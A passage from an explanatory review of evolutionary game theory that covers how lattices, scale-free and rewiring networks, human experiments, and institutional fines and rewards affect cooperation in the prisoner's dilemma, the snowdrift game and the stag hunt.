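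Hauert and Michael Doebeli challenged the belief that lattices promote cooperation in 2004 with a snowdrift game. They set R = 1, P = 0 and S = 2 − T, with T between 1 and 2, so the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population is 2 − T. On a square lattice with eight neighbours, players followed the replicator rule, a local version of the replicator equation in which they imitated only better-earning neighbours. The lattice raised the share of cooperators slightly when T was low, but reduced it at medium and high values.

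Hauert and Doebeli explained the result by the shape of the clusters. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive in compact clusters, which limit their contact with defectors, as Hauert also explains on his tutorial site, EvoLudo. In the snowdrift game, the best choice is the opposite of what most neighbours do. A defector with few cooperating neighbours does better by cooperating, so thin arms of cooperators grow outwards. A defector in a notch between two arms has many cooperating neighbours and does better by continuing to defect, so the notches do not fill in and the clusters stay ragged.

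The result agrees in direction with the equation for pairwise comparison, which predicts that a network helps cooperators in this game when T is below 1.5 and harms them when T is above 1.5. But other simulations of the same kind of game gave different results. In 1996, Timothy Killingback and Doebeli found that a lattice increased cooperation in the hawk-dove game. In 2005, Marko Sysi-Aho and colleagues simulated players who chose the best reply to their neighbours' current moves. Like Hauert and Doebeli, they found more cooperation for some values of T and less for others, but the pattern was reversed.

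Roca and colleagues also found a gap in the explanation based on cluster shapes. Nowak and May's game lies almost exactly on the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. If the payoffs alone made clusters compact on one side and ragged on the other, cooperation should change abruptly at that boundary, yet the payoffs and equilibria both change continuously across it.

### One set of simulations for all four games

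Roca and colleagues fixed R = 1 and P = 0 and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 1,681 games. They ran each game 100 times with 10,000 players for 10,000 rounds, usually starting with half the players cooperating. They used lattices with four, six and eight neighbours, random regular networks with the same numbers of neighbours, and several update rules.

The conflicting results on the snowdrift game came from different update rules. Nowak and May, as well as Killingback and Doebeli, had used unconditional imitation, under which a lattice with six or eight neighbours increased cooperation in both the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma. Hauert and Doebeli had used the replicator rule, under which the lattice reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game and had a negligible effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Under a given rule, results changed smoothly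 across the boundary between the two games.

The stag hunt was the only dilemma in which lattices with six or eight neighbours helped cooperation under every rule, though only weakly when players copied with probability proportional to payoffs. For example, when T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, the tipping point is 65 per cent, so a well-mixed population that starts with half cooperators ends in full defection. On a lattice with eight neighbours and the replicator rule, cooperators with few cooperating neighbours disappeared first, while the others grew into compact clusters that covered the lattice. Under unconditional imitation, cooperators took over even from a starting share of one third. This fits the border condition, since G + F is 0.3, below the limit of 0.67.

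Clustering helps cooperation in the stag hunt but hinders it in the snowdrift game. Roca and colleagues attribute this contrast to the share of cooperators among a player's own neighbours. Suppose that, for players around clusters, where strategies change, this local share is ten percentage points above the overall share. A stag hunt with a tipping point of 67 per cent then tips towards cooperation when the overall share is only 57 per cent. In a snowdrift game with a balance at 67 per cent, cooperation stops growing when the local share reaches that level, so the overall share stays at 57 per cent. The ten-point gap cannot hold for every player at once, because on a regular network the local shares average out to the overall share.

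In the snowdrift game, clusters of cooperators also break up soon after they form, because the defectors around them gain more than the cooperators do. This is why the loss of cooperation in the snowdrift game was smaller than the gain in the stag hunt. Clusters do not break up this way under unconditional imitation, because their borders advance evenly, without the random errors that make them ragged.

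Triangles, in which two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other, make a large difference to cooperation. A lattice with four neighbours has no triangles, and the results there resembled those on a random network. With six or eight neighbours, about two fifths of the pairs of neighbours are linked. A player who switches to cooperation by copying a neighbour then has other cooperators nearby, because the two share some neighbours. Rewiring about 1 per cent of the links at random, which creates shortcuts but preserves most triangles, hardly changed the final share of cooperators.

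Weaker selection made the lattice's effects smaller and more even. When players often copied a worse-earning neighbour, the lattice affected the stag hunt about as much as the snowdrift game, as Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation for pairwise comparison predicts. The predictions in the weak-selection table may therefore not hold under strong selection. In the snowdrift game, for example, death-birth updating is predicted to produce more cooperators under weak selection, but the replicator rule produces fewer under strong selection.

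### How much the prisoner's dilemma gains

Spatial structure became known for promoting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the gain is small under most update rules. Hauert concluded in 2002 that it often helps cooperation in this game, almost regardless of the update rule. Roca and colleagues object that he stopped each simulation after 48 rounds, although populations of that size need well over 1,000 to settle. In their own simulations, cooperation rose substantially only under unconditional imitation.

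Networks also do little to support cooperation under weak selection. With eight neighbours, even death-birth updating leaves a prisoner's dilemma at full defection if both gaps exceed one seventh of R − P. Roca and colleagues make this calculation but swap the names of death-birth and imitation updating in their list. The smaller gap in games A and B is a quarter of R − P, so both games meet this condition.

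Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, measured the remaining advantage precisely. They simulated the donation game on square lattices with four neighbours, some with more than a million players, who updated by pairwise comparison with a random neighbour. The noise level, K, is the inverse of the intensity of selection. With K = 0.1, cooperators survived only if the cost was below 2.1 per cent of the benefit, so the benefit had to be about 47 times the cost, compared with 4 times under death-birth updating and weak selection. An advantage this narrow would fall between the grid points of Roca and colleagues, which were 0.05 apart.

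Under strong selection on a lattice, cooperators and defectors coexist in the donation game, even though its two payoff gaps are equal. Neither a well-mixed population nor the replicator equation on graphs allows this. Pair approximation also predicts coexistence when selection is this strong, but over far too wide a range of costs.

The lattice can also reduce cooperation. Hauert and Szabó let the cost become negative, so that cooperating benefits both players and the game becomes a harmony game. Defectors still survived until the cooperator's own gain reached 6.9 per cent of the benefit. With b = 1 and a gain of 0.04, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4, while each of its neighbours earns 3.16, so one of them probably copies it. The two defectors now earn 3 each, less than the cooperators around them, so one is likely to switch back, leaving a single defector, and the cycle repeats.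 At this noise level, the range of costs in which the lattice preserves some defectors is more than three times as wide as the range in which it preserves some cooperators.

More noise makes this harmful kind of defection less important. It also helps cooperators up to a point. The highest cost they could bear peaked at K of about 0.3 and fell towards zero when noise was very low or very high.

Hauert and Szabó then separated the neighbours a player meets from those it copies. Players still met their four nearest neighbours but compared payoffs with the four diagonal ones. This split the lattice into two groups, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and players met only the other group and copied only their own. With K = 0.5, cooperators survived in both groups up to a cost of 4.1 per cent of the benefit. Below 0.74 per cent, one group had many cooperators and the other had few.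 Below 0.18 per cent, one group usually ended up all cooperators and the other all defectors, so every defector collected the full benefit from all four partners and every cooperator received nothing.

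## Networks with hubs and networks that change

On lattices and regular networks, everyone has the same number of neighbours. In most social networks, many people have a few contacts and a few people, called hubs, have a great many. In a scale-free network, the number of players with k neighbours falls only as a power of k, so some hubs have a very large number of neighbours. The standard method for building one, by Barabási and Albert, adds players one at a time and links each to existing players, favouring those who already have many links.

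### Why hubs tend to end up cooperating

Suppose each player adds up their payoffs over all their neighbours, then looks at one neighbour at random. If that neighbour earned more, the player copies their strategy with a probability that grows with the difference. Let R = 1, T = 1.5 and S = P = 0, and consider a hub with 50 neighbours, each of whom has four neighbours. Each of the hub's neighbours can earn at most 6. If half of them cooperate, the hub earns 25 by cooperating and 37.5 by defecting, so its neighbours tend to copy it in either case.

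A hub's neighbours copy its strategy, so a cooperating hub's payoff rises towards 50, while a defecting hub's payoff falls towards zero because it earns nothing from other defectors. Once only one neighbour still cooperates, the defecting hub earns 1.5. If that neighbour has two other cooperating partners, the neighbour earns 2, so the hub may copy it and start cooperating. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, concludes that a well-connected player sticks to cooperation but not to defection. In his simulations, hubs settled on cooperation early and changed strategy less often than players with few links.

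The influence of hubs also depends on how players are replaced. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, show this with three players in a line who play no game. Under death-birth updating, the middle player's offspring fills a dead player's site two times in three. Under birth-death updating, an end player's offspring replaces the middle player two times in three, so having more neighbours is a disadvantage.

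### How much hubs raise cooperation

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, simulated 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start, who followed the copying rule described above. They set R = 1 and P = 0 and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. They compared a well-mixed population with three networks in which players had four neighbours on average:

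- a random network in which most players have a similar number of links
- a Barabási–Albert network, in which the oldest players are hubs and tend to be linked to one another
- the same Barabási–Albert network after many random swaps of link ends, which leave each player's number of links unchanged but remove the ties between hubs

Cooperation rose in all three dilemmas, and more on the scale-free networks than on the random one. On the Barabási–Albert network, defectors disappeared from the whole snowdrift region. Cooperators also took over many stag hunts, and in the prisoner's dilemma they survived at larger punishment gaps than they did on the other networks.

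Santos and colleagues present these results as maps, without an average for each game. *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* (Antonioni and Tomassini, 2011) gives averages for 2,000 players, with the same range of payoffs and the same copying rule. The well-mixed figures in the table come from the replicator equation with half the players cooperating at the start.

| Average share of cooperators | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt |
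|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Barabási–Albert network | 13% | 82% | 62% |
| Network rewired at random, then fixed | 7% | 70% | 59% |

Santos and colleagues found that scale-free networks largely cancel the effect of a high T, while a negative S remains a strong obstacle to cooperation. Cooperation increases most in the snowdrift game, where Hauert and Doebeli had found that a lattice often reduces it, and only slightly in the prisoner's dilemma.

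A hub's payoffs may explain why. Rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, game A has T = 2 and S = −0.25, and game B has T = 1.25 and S = −1. A cooperating hub earns more than zero only if the share of its neighbours that cooperate exceeds −S/(1 − S), which is 20 per cent in game A and 50 per cent in game B. If 40 per cent of its 50 neighbours cooperate, it earns 12.5 in game A and loses 10 in game B. T does not affect this threshold, and a high T raises a defecting hub's payoff only until its neighbours copy it. Hubs should therefore help cooperation more in a temptation-driven prisoner's dilemma than in a punishment-driven one with the same total gap.

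### What the whole population appears to play

These simulations show only where a population ends up. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, measured the direction of change along the way. Their players faced a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, P = 0, T = B and S = 1 − B. T − R and P − S both equal B − 1, so this is a donation game. At each step, a random player copied a random neighbour with a probability that rose with the neighbour's total payoff minus the player's own.

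In a well-mixed population, the probability that the number of cooperators rises or falls by one depends only on how many there are. On a network it also depends on where they are, so no simple formula gives the direction of change. Pinheiro and colleagues computed it numerically:

1. For each player, they calculated the probability of switching strategy at the next update, given the player's neighbours and everyone's current payoffs.
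2. They added up these probabilities for all defectors, subtracted the total for all cooperators, and divided by the number of players. A positive result means that cooperation tends to increase.
3. They recorded the result together with the current share of cooperators.
4. They averaged all the results recorded at the same share, over 20 million simulations on 1,000 networks of each type, starting from every possible share of cooperators.

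The averages form a curve that plays the same role as the advantage of cooperating in a well-mixed population. In a well-mixed donation game, cooperation declines whatever the share of cooperators. On random networks where everyone had four neighbours, the curve was positive over a middle range of cooperator shares and negative above it, so the population hovered around a stable mixture, as in a snowdrift game. The share of cooperators in that mixture fell as B rose. The curve was negative when cooperators were very rare, because a cooperator without cooperating neighbours always does badly, but this had little effect on the outcome.

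On Barabási–Albert networks with the same average number of links, the main feature was a tipping point in the share of cooperators, as in a stag hunt. Once there were enough cooperators to occupy and keep the hubs, cooperation spread from there, usually to the whole population. The tipping point rose with B.

Both curves change over time. Cooperation at first declines everywhere because the initial cooperators are scattered at random and have no clusters to protect them. The stable mixture on the regular network appears only once clusters have formed. On the Barabási–Albert network, the tipping point falls as cooperators gather around hubs. Two runs with B = 1.25 both started with half the players cooperating, but one ended in full cooperation and the other in full defection. In the first, enough cooperators remained until the tipping point dropped below their share.

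These results limit the rule that the larger gap decides between partial cooperation and bistability. In a donation game the gaps are equal, so the rule predicts neither, yet one network produced partial cooperation and the other bistability. Pinheiro and colleagues add that no two-player game in a well-mixed population can reproduce their curves exactly, because the advantage line in such a game crosses zero at most once, while their curves can cross it twice.

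The rule holds better under weak selection on regular networks, where Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation lowers both gaps by the same amount, so a game keeps its type. Selection strength seems to matter less when there are hubs. *How selection pressure changes the nature of social dilemmas in structured populations* reports that homogeneous networks are very sensitive to it, while strongly heterogeneous ones reliably produce a tipping point. Hubs can also override a large temptation gap. The snowdrift game is always temptation-driven, but on Barabási–Albert networks it ended in full cooperation instead of a mixture of cooperation and defection.

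### Do more partners mean more income?

Santos et al. and Pinheiro et al. summed each player's payoffs over all its partners and set P to 0. Both choices favour cooperating hubs. The main objection to these results is that a player with 50 partners may not earn 50 times as much as a player with one.

One alternative is to divide each player's total by the number of partners. If everyone has the same number, this only weakens selection, and *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) confirms that the condition for regular networks is still b/c > k. On a network with hubs, averaging changes the game itself. In a donation game between a hub with 50 partners and a player with four, a hub that cooperates loses c/50 and gives the other player b/4, while the other player loses c/4 by cooperating and gives the hub b/50. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that players in different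 positions play different games under averaging, but play the same game at different rates when payoffs are added up. Averaging can remove the advantage of scale-free networks altogether. As Luthi and colleagues point out, it also exposes hubs to neighbours who have only one link. Such a neighbour averages T by defecting on a cooperating hub, and no cooperator can average more than R.

Masuda kept the adding up but charged every player a cost h for each link, which lowers all four payoffs by h. He compared scale-free networks with random regular ones, using 5,000 players with an average of eight neighbours and the payoffs R = 1 and S = P = 0. On the regular networks, h made no difference. On the scale-free ones, the results fell into three ranges:

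| Cost per link | What happened on scale-free networks |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Hubs earned most and spread cooperation |
| 0.24 to 2 | Players with more links earned less. At h = 0.3 these networks had more cooperators than regular ones only for T up to 1.4, at h = 0.6 only up to 1.1, and at h = 1 never |
| Above 2 | Players with few links kept their first strategy for up to 300,000 generations or more, and hubs copied them |

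So a cost of about a quarter of the reward for mutual cooperation is enough to start eroding the advantage. A positive P also protects defecting hubs. In game A with its original payoffs, where P = 1, a defecting hub whose 50 neighbours all defect still earns 50, while a neighbour with four links can earn at most 20. Only another well-connected player could displace the hub, so the process that brings down a defecting hub when P = 0 mostly stops working.

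Luthi and colleagues replied to the technical part of this objection. They measured each payoff from the minimum that a player can guarantee itself, which in a prisoner's dilemma is P, so that adding a constant to every payoff would not affect the totals. With this correction, scale-free networks still supported appreciable cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the hawk-dove game and the stag hunt. They also defended adding up payoffs in principle, arguing that people with many contacts have evidently managed to establish and maintain them. The correction makes the model consistent, but in a prisoner's dilemma it amounts to setting P to 0, which is the assumption in dispute. Whether hubs help cooperation in a given case depends on whether an extra contact is worth having even when that contact defects.

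The advantage also shrank in studies listed by Antonioni and Tomassini, either because players tended to conform or because they chose the best reply to their neighbours instead of copying the successful ones.

### Dropping partners who defect

Hubs can form as players change partners. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) began with regular networks of 1,000 players and let players change partners as well as strategies. Everyone prefers a cooperating partner, whatever their own strategy, so a player linked to a defector may try to move the link to one of that defector's other neighbours. If the two linked players disagree about keeping the link, the one with the higher total payoff is more likely to decide.

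The ratio W measures how often players change links relative to how often they change strategies. With W = 4, four out of five updates concern links. In the hardest game that Santos and colleagues studied, with T = 2 and S = −1, the benefit of cooperation is only twice its cost. With 30 links per player, the condition for fixed regular networks would require the benefit to be more than 30 times the cost. Yet cooperators took over completely once W exceeded about 4. This critical value rose with the number of links and the intensity of selection.

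The networks became uneven in the process, and most uneven near the critical W. At that point only a few cooperators survive, and they attract so many links that they become hubs. When players change links faster, more cooperators survive and share the links.

*Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks* (2007), a review, describes an analysis by Pacheco and colleagues that explains why such changes help. When links change quickly, the population behaves as if it were playing a different game, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game like the stag hunt. To see how, take the rescaled payoffs of games A and B, and suppose that links between a cooperator and a defector are broken so often that they exist only a third as often as links between players of the same type. T and S then contribute a third as much to total payoffs:

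| | T | S | Temptation gap | Punishment gap | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.33 | 0.08 | 20% |
| Game B | 0.42 | −0.33 | −0.58 | 0.33 | 36% |

Both games become stag hunts, although game A began as temptation-driven. When cooperators drop defectors, defectors gain less from cooperators, so the temptation gap can become negative. Cooperators also lose less to defectors, but they still lose, so the punishment gap stays positive. Repeated meetings have the same effect for a similar reason. The larger gap still decides the outcome, but the gaps have to be measured after players have changed partners.

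### Links that change at random

Changing links helps cooperators only if the changes respond to how partners behave. Antonioni and Tomassini replaced the whole Barabási–Albert network with a new one at regular intervals, while players kept their strategies. Average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 13 to 2.5 per cent with a new network every ten rounds, and to 0.9 per cent with a new one every round. At the same two rates of replacement, cooperation fell from 82 per cent to 78 and 57 per cent in the snowdrift game, and from 62 per cent to 49 and 36 per cent in the stag hunt. Each new network had hubs as large as the last, but a cooperator who had gathered cooperating neighbours lost them at the next change.

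Milder disturbances had similar effects. When Antonioni and Tomassini swapped the ends of two random links after every strategy update, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 1.7 per cent. Random changes made little difference when players always copied their best-earning neighbour, but under that rule cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma reached only 3 per cent even on the fixed network.

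### People on networks

All these models assume that players copy neighbours who earn more. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the models' predictions on 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools. They placed 625 students on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network with between 2 and 16 neighbours. Payoffs were R = 7, T = 10 and S = P = 0, so the punishment gap was zero. In each round, each student chose one action to play against all their neighbours.

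Cooperation started at about 60 per cent and fell to about 30 per cent over 51 rounds, with almost identical curves on the two networks. In a second treatment, where neighbours changed every round, cooperation was low from the start. Students were more likely to cooperate if many neighbours had just cooperated, but mainly when the students themselves had cooperated too. Their neighbours' payoffs did not predict their choices. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted the result using a model in which players behave this way. If people do not copy high earners, a hub's high earnings give it no special influence.

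The experiment was not an ideal test of the effect of hubs. Players saw their neighbours' payoffs per link, and theory predicts little or no advantage from hubs when players compare average payoffs. The experiment also used only one network of each kind, and the uneven one had few well-connected players.

Other experiments had also found no effect of network shape. In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) ran 113 online experiments in which 24 people contributed to shared pots with their neighbours. Average contributions did not differ significantly between five network shapes, which ranged from separate cliques to a random regular network.

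Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that most earlier experiments had used payoffs with b/c smaller than the number of neighbours k, for which theory predicts no effect. In Suri and Watts's experiments, for example, b/c was effectively 2.67 and k was 5. Rand and colleagues arranged people in rings, with each person linked to the nearest k/2 people on either side.

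In the first experiment, 109 students played 50 rounds with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when the experimenters reshuffled them every round. In the second, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds with b/c and k each set to 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation levelled off when b/c exceeded k and kept declining otherwise. Clusters of cooperators formed only in games where b/c exceeded k. In those games, people whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent in the other games.

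The Spanish experiment remains a problem for this explanation, because its payoffs on the lattice satisfied the general form of the condition. Rand and colleagues suggest that the high-school students may have experimented more, and note that there was only one run per network. They also suggest that the condition might matter to people who do not copy high earners, because if b/c exceeds k, a single cooperating neighbour covers the cost of cooperating. But in the Spanish experiment cooperating cost nothing when neighbours defected, and cooperation still declined.

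For games with unequal gaps, Rand and colleagues' condition depends only on the sum of the gaps, so it is the same for games A and B. These experiments therefore show when a fixed network helps, but they cannot show whether a large temptation gap and a large punishment gap lead people to different outcomes.

The evidence that people cooperate more when they can choose their partners is more consistent. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high if players could change links often, because they dropped defectors and linked to cooperators. Cooperation failed when players could change links only rarely. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation began at about 70 per cent and fell by round 15 to 43 per cent on fixed networks and 57 per cent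 where players received random suggestions about which links to change.

In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid while playing a prisoner's dilemma and found that mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as the cooperators at their edges grew tired of being exploited.

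Experiments may also understate how well fixed networks support cooperation, because players usually have to treat all their neighbours alike. A cooperator who wants to stop helping one defector must stop helping everyone. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) notes that cooperation on fixed networks rose when people could choose separately for each neighbour. Each link then becomes its own repeated game, and a player can respond to one partner's defection without harming the others.

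## Penalties for defectors and rewards for cooperators

Fines and rewards are meant to weaken the incentives to defect, which relatedness, repeated meetings and fixed neighbours do unintentionally. How a fine or reward changes the two gaps depends on who pays and how the money is divided, so it can leave the game's type unchanged or reverse it.

### Fines from an outside authority

Suppose an outside authority fines every defector f after each meeting, whether the partner cooperated or defected. T and P both fall by f, so both gaps also fall by f, and games A and B behave as in the earlier table of equal reductions. With f = 1, game A settles at one third cooperators and game B has a tipping point at two thirds.

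A reward of 1 for every cooperator raises R and S by 1. It changes the gaps between defectors' and cooperators' payoffs just as the fine does, so the population moves in the same way, but the players' incomes differ. In game A's mixture, everyone earns an average of 1.33 per meeting under the fine and 2.33 under the reward. If the authority returns the fines in equal shares, or pays for the rewards with an equal tax, everyone ends up with 2 either way, compared with 1 under full defection. Penalties do worse than rewards when they destroy value instead of transferring it, as prison sentences do.

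The two policies also differ in how long they cost money. Once game B's population has passed its tipping point and everybody cooperates, an authority that fines defectors has nobody left to fine, but one that rewards cooperators has to keep paying every player after every meeting, because without the reward the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

### When cooperators do the fining

Often no authority exists to punish defectors, so cooperators have to do it themselves. Suppose every cooperator pays k to impose a fine f on each defector they meet. A defector who meets a cooperator then gets T − f, and the cooperator gets S − k. Defectors don't fine each other, so P stays the same. The temptation gap falls by f and the punishment gap rises by k.

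With f = 3 and k = 1, game A has T = 2 and S = −0.5, so G = −1 and F = 1.5. Game A had the larger temptation gap before these sanctions, but it is now a stag hunt with a tipping point at 60 per cent. It is punishment-driven in two senses, since cooperators punish defectors and P − S is now the larger gap. The same sanctions turn game B into a stag hunt with a tipping point at about 55 per cent.

Sanctions of this kind have two weaknesses. First, if the fine is smaller than the temptation gap, defectors still earn more than the cooperators who impose it. In game A, a fine of 1.5 that costs cooperators 1 leaves both gaps positive, and a few cooperators among defectors die out faster than they would without sanctions. Second, sanctions widen the punishment gap, so full defection stays stable however large the fine is. With k = 1, raising the fine in game A from 3 to 10 lowers the tipping point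 from 60 to 16 per cent, but no fine lowers it to zero.

Costly sanctions can destroy cooperation that would have survived without them. The snowdrift game with R = 3, S = 1.5, T = 4 and P = 1 settles at one third cooperators. If each cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff to fine a defector 0.6, the gaps become G = T − R = 0.4 and F = P − S = 0.5. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperators disappear.

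Cooperators can also reward one another. If each gives up k to add v to the payoff of every cooperator they meet, R rises by v − k and the other payoffs stay the same, so only the temptation gap shrinks. With v = 4 and k = 1, game A has G = −1 and F = 0.5, which makes it a stag hunt with a tipping point at one third. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) derives general formulas for both cases, which give the same 60 per cent and one third.

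The effect of a fine also depends on what happens to the victim. If a defector pays the fine to the cooperator it exploited, T falls by f and S rises by f. Both gaps then fall by f, as they do under an outside authority, and game A reaches a stable mixture again. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) represents the effect on the victim with one number, η, in a model where the strength of sanctions also adapts to the level of cooperation. At η = 1 the cooperator receives everything the defector loses, at η = 0 it receives nothing, and at negative values it loses too. A sanction that lowers G by some amount lowers F by η times that amount. A negative η therefore works like fining at one's own expense and pushes a game towards bistability. *Punishment in bipartite societies*, where cooperators bear the cost of punishing, also reports bistability once the punishment is strong enough.

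### Dividing a fixed budget

The fines and rewards so far had a fixed size, but many institutions have a fixed budget instead. Suppose an institution in a donation game with cost c spends B per member of the population on rewards. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, each cooperator receives B/x, and the advantage of cooperating is B/x − c. Cooperation therefore spreads when x is below B/c and declines when x is above it, so the population has a stable mixture at x = B/c.

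If the institution spends the money on fines, each defector loses B/(1 − x), assuming that each unit of money buys one unit of fine. The advantage of cooperating is B/(1 − x) − c, which is positive when x is above 1 − B/c, so that share is a tipping point. With c = 1 and B = 0.25, the amounts are:

| Share of cooperators | Reward per cooperator | Fine per defector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.50 | 0.28 |
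| 25% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 2.50 |

Cooperating gives the higher payoff wherever the incentive exceeds the cost of 1. Rewards therefore lead to 25 per cent cooperators from any mixed start, while fines lead to full cooperation if more than 75 per cent cooperate at the start and to full defection if fewer do. The donation game without incentives has neither a stable mixture nor a tipping point, and both arise here because a fixed sum is divided among a changing number of people.

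Sasaki (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, derives the same pattern for groups of n people who play a public goods game, in which members pay into a common pot that grows and benefits the others. The institution spends B per member on each group. Under fines, the advantage of cooperating is

B(1 + x + x² + … + xⁿ⁻¹) − c

and under rewards 1 − x replaces x. In very large groups the sums approach 1/(1 − x) and 1/x, which gives the simple formulas above. In groups of five, with c = 1 and B = 0.25, the mixture contains 11 per cent cooperators and the tipping point is at 89 per cent. In groups of 20, the figures are already 25 and 75 per cent. The mixture and the tipping point exist only if B lies between c/n and c. Below c/n, even a lone cooperator who collects the group's whole reward does not recover the cost.

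In a two-player game, the institution has 2B to spend on each pair. With rewards, a lone cooperator receives all of it and two cooperators get B each, so the punishment gap falls by 2B and the temptation gap by only B. With fines, a lone defector loses 2B and two defectors lose B each, so the temptation gap falls by 2B and the punishment gap by only B. Shared rewards therefore push a game towards the temptation-driven type, and shared fines push it towards the punishment-driven type.

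The effect of fines still depends on the game's original payoff gaps. Suppose an institution spends 0.6 per head on fines in a well-mixed population that plays game A. The advantage of cooperating is 0.6/(1 − x) − (0.5 + 1.5x), which is zero when the share of cooperators, x, is 12 or 54 per cent. A population that starts with some cooperators but fewer than 54 per cent settles at 12 per cent, while one that starts above 54 per cent reaches full cooperation. The mixture at 12 per cent is stable because the game's incentive to defect grows as cooperators become more common, and the tipping point at 54 per cent arises because the fines are then divided among fewer defectors.

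An institution can avoid both the mixture and the trap by switching from rewards to fines. A fixed sum has the most effect when few people share it, so it should reward cooperators while they are the minority and fine defectors once defectors are the minority. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015), in *First carrot, then stick*, proved that this policy gives defectors the smallest possible advantage at every share of cooperators. The best time to switch is when half the population cooperates if rewards and fines are equally effective, and earlier if fines are more effective. In one of their examples, groups of five play a public goods game in which contributing has a net cost of 0.6. Rewards alone or fines alone guarantee full cooperation only if the budget exceeds 0.6 per head, while switching between them requires about 0.31.

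*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) reaches the same rule by instead fixing the size of each incentive and letting the total cost vary. Its institution counts cooperators and defectors, and either rewards all the cooperators or fines all the defectors, whichever costs less.

Whether fines or rewards are better depends on the measure used. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012), in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, compare the cost of reaching full cooperation and favour fines. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) compares the payoffs of the whole population and finds that sufficiently efficient rewards do better than punishment at any given budget. Rewards are added to these payoffs, while fines are subtracted from them.

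### What changes when people can stay out

In Sasaki's model with compulsory participation, a population can be trapped in defection. With groups of five and a budget of 0.25, it escapes only if about 89 per cent of its members already cooperate. Otherwise the institution has to spend the full cost of cooperating, 1 per head. Sasaki and his colleagues found in 2012 that a much smaller fine is enough if people may decline to take part.

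Those who decline to join earn nothing. Those who join pay an entrance fee, so a group of defectors loses money, but the fee is low enough that a group of cooperators still profits. Without incentives, the population cycles. Defectors replace cooperators, people then leave because there is nobody left to exploit, and cooperators do well among the few who return until defectors exploit them again.

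A fine just above c/n breaks the cycle, because a lone defector among cooperators now loses more than it gains. A population of defectors still cannot move directly to cooperation, but its members stop taking part to avoid the entrance fee. Cooperation spreads once cooperators make up a large enough share of those who take part. When hardly anyone takes part, a few newcomers determine that share, and sooner or later nearly all of them happen to be cooperators. They do better than the people who stayed out, so others join and cooperate, and defectors can no longer invade. In groups of five, this needs a budget of just over 0.2 per head instead of 1, although the population may swing sharply between the three strategies before it settles.

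Unlike risk dominance, this process favours full cooperation even if only a small range of starting points leads to it in the compulsory game.

The same freedom to leave does little to help rewards. In Sasaki's example, groups have five members, contributing costs 1, the entrance fee is 0.5 and contributions triple in value. With a reward budget of 0.25 per head and compulsory participation, 11 per cent cooperate. Participants then lose about 0.17 on average, so they leave if they can. Taking part gives a higher payoff than staying out only when more than one sixth of participants cooperate, which requires a budget of about 0.28 per head.

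Sasaki and colleagues assume an authority that can collect entrance fees, exclude people who do not pay and punish only defectors. They compare this arrangement to a contract, which people sign freely but are penalized for breaking. They do not explain how such an authority arises. They found the same result in several variations, including capping each fine and punishing only one defector as an example to others, as long as a defector's expected fine falls as the number of defectors rises.

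However, in an experiment with a modified public goods game, *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013) found that punishment alone raised cooperation more than rewards alone. When players could also leave, rewards had the stronger effect. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that combining exit with rewards leads people to expect better behaviour from others. The models do not include this effect because their players imitate success and have no expectations.

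### Cooperators who leave the fining to others

When cooperators pay for sanctions themselves, some may cooperate but leave others to fine defectors. Game theorists call these players second-order free-riders.

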